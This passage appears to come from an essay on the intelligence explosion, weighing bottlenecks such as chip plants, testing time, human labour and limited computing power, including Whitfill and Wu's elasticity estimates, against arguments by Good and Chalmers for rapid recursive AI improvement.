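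Thorstad points out that producing a better chip, once it has been designed, still requires mining materials, building plants and equipment, and generating a great deal of energy. New chip plants already cost billions of dollars. He accepts that people may be able to speed up these processes, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A new program may not need a new factory, but developers still have to train and test it.

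Thorstad illustrates the problem with an example he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be made faster but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

Suppose each new machine takes ten months, nine to design and one to test. If design becomes a hundred times as fast, the total falls to 1.09 months, so the process is about nine times as fast. Even if design took no time, testing would still take a month.

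Thorstad's example of speeding up nine tenths of the component processes works only if those processes take up nine tenths of the time. If testing were one step out of ten but took half the time, speeding up the other nine could at most double the overall speed.

This bottleneck limits how quickly new machines appear, not how intelligent they can become. Thorstad cites the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who in 2012 set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. If a new machine appears each month and is 10% more intelligent than the last, even the thousandfold rise takes only six years after the first AI+. The bottleneck rules out Solomonoff's shrinking design cycle, but six years is well within the "soon after" of Chalmers's premise, which means within decades.

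Slow construction is a bigger threat to that premise. If every machine needed a new kind of chip plant, and each plant took three years to build, 48 machines would take 144 years. The speed of Good's series therefore depends partly on how many of the improvements can run on computers that already exist.

People may be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that is possible when AI can do only some of the tasks, even with unlimited computing power:

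maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, which is also the research capacity without AI, and α is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The formula applies when σ is between 0 and 1.

As σ approaches 0, extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is then 10 times the original capacity, because all the researchers can move to the remaining 10% and give each of those tasks 10 times as much labour as before. Thorstad's example happens to give the same figure, but the limit here is much more sensitive to the details. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 100 times the original capacity. If AI can also do 99% of the tasks, it rises to 10,000 times.

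This limit disappears once AI can do every task, so it wouldn't hold back Good's ultraintelligent machine. But it could hold back Chalmers's AI+, which may still need human help with part of the research.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Even a machine that needs no human help may run short of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research uses computing power for experiments, for running the AI systems that do the research, and for training new models. A shortage for any of these uses could slow progress.

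Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can make up for limited computing power. Like Eth and Davidson, they imagined AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the AI can get more from the same computers by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on a smaller scale. If they are complements, ideas eventually accumulate faster than the computers can test them, and adding more AI researchers achieves almost nothing.

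The outcome again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between computing power and labour. If it is above 1, a software explosion is possible, provided that the returns to research, which the parameter r is meant to measure, are high enough. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of computers caps research effort, and growth could keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

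Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They measured how much the companies increased their computing power per employee in response, since a strong response suggests that computing power can stand in for labour.

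They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers:

- **Counting computing power itself.** The elasticity came out at 2.58, well above 1. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power are then strong substitutes, and limited hardware needn't prevent an explosion.
- **Counting experiments near the size of the largest models.** The elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

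The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Computing power became cheaper, but an experiment close to the size of the largest models needed so much more of it that the experiment's price rose faster than wages. Which answer is right depends on whether researchers need experiments that large or can learn enough from smaller ones.

The data are insufficient to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's annual research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

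The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently. The first version then no longer shows that labour and computing power are substitutes, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks. Since people did nearly all the research in this period, we can't learn much from either version about what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same.

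If the second answer is right, it fits Chalmers's argument better than Good's. A shortage of computing power is a resource limit, which Chalmers listed in 2012 as a situational defeater, so his conclusion already allows for it. Good made no such exception. His machine could design a better one but might have to wait for people to build more computers before it could test the design.

More intelligence could still shorten the wait. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, which assumes that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments. An AI that drew better conclusions from them could make more progress on the same computers. This would be the kind of gain Good had in mind, because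 it would come from the machine being a better designer than the people who made it, rather than from running more copies.
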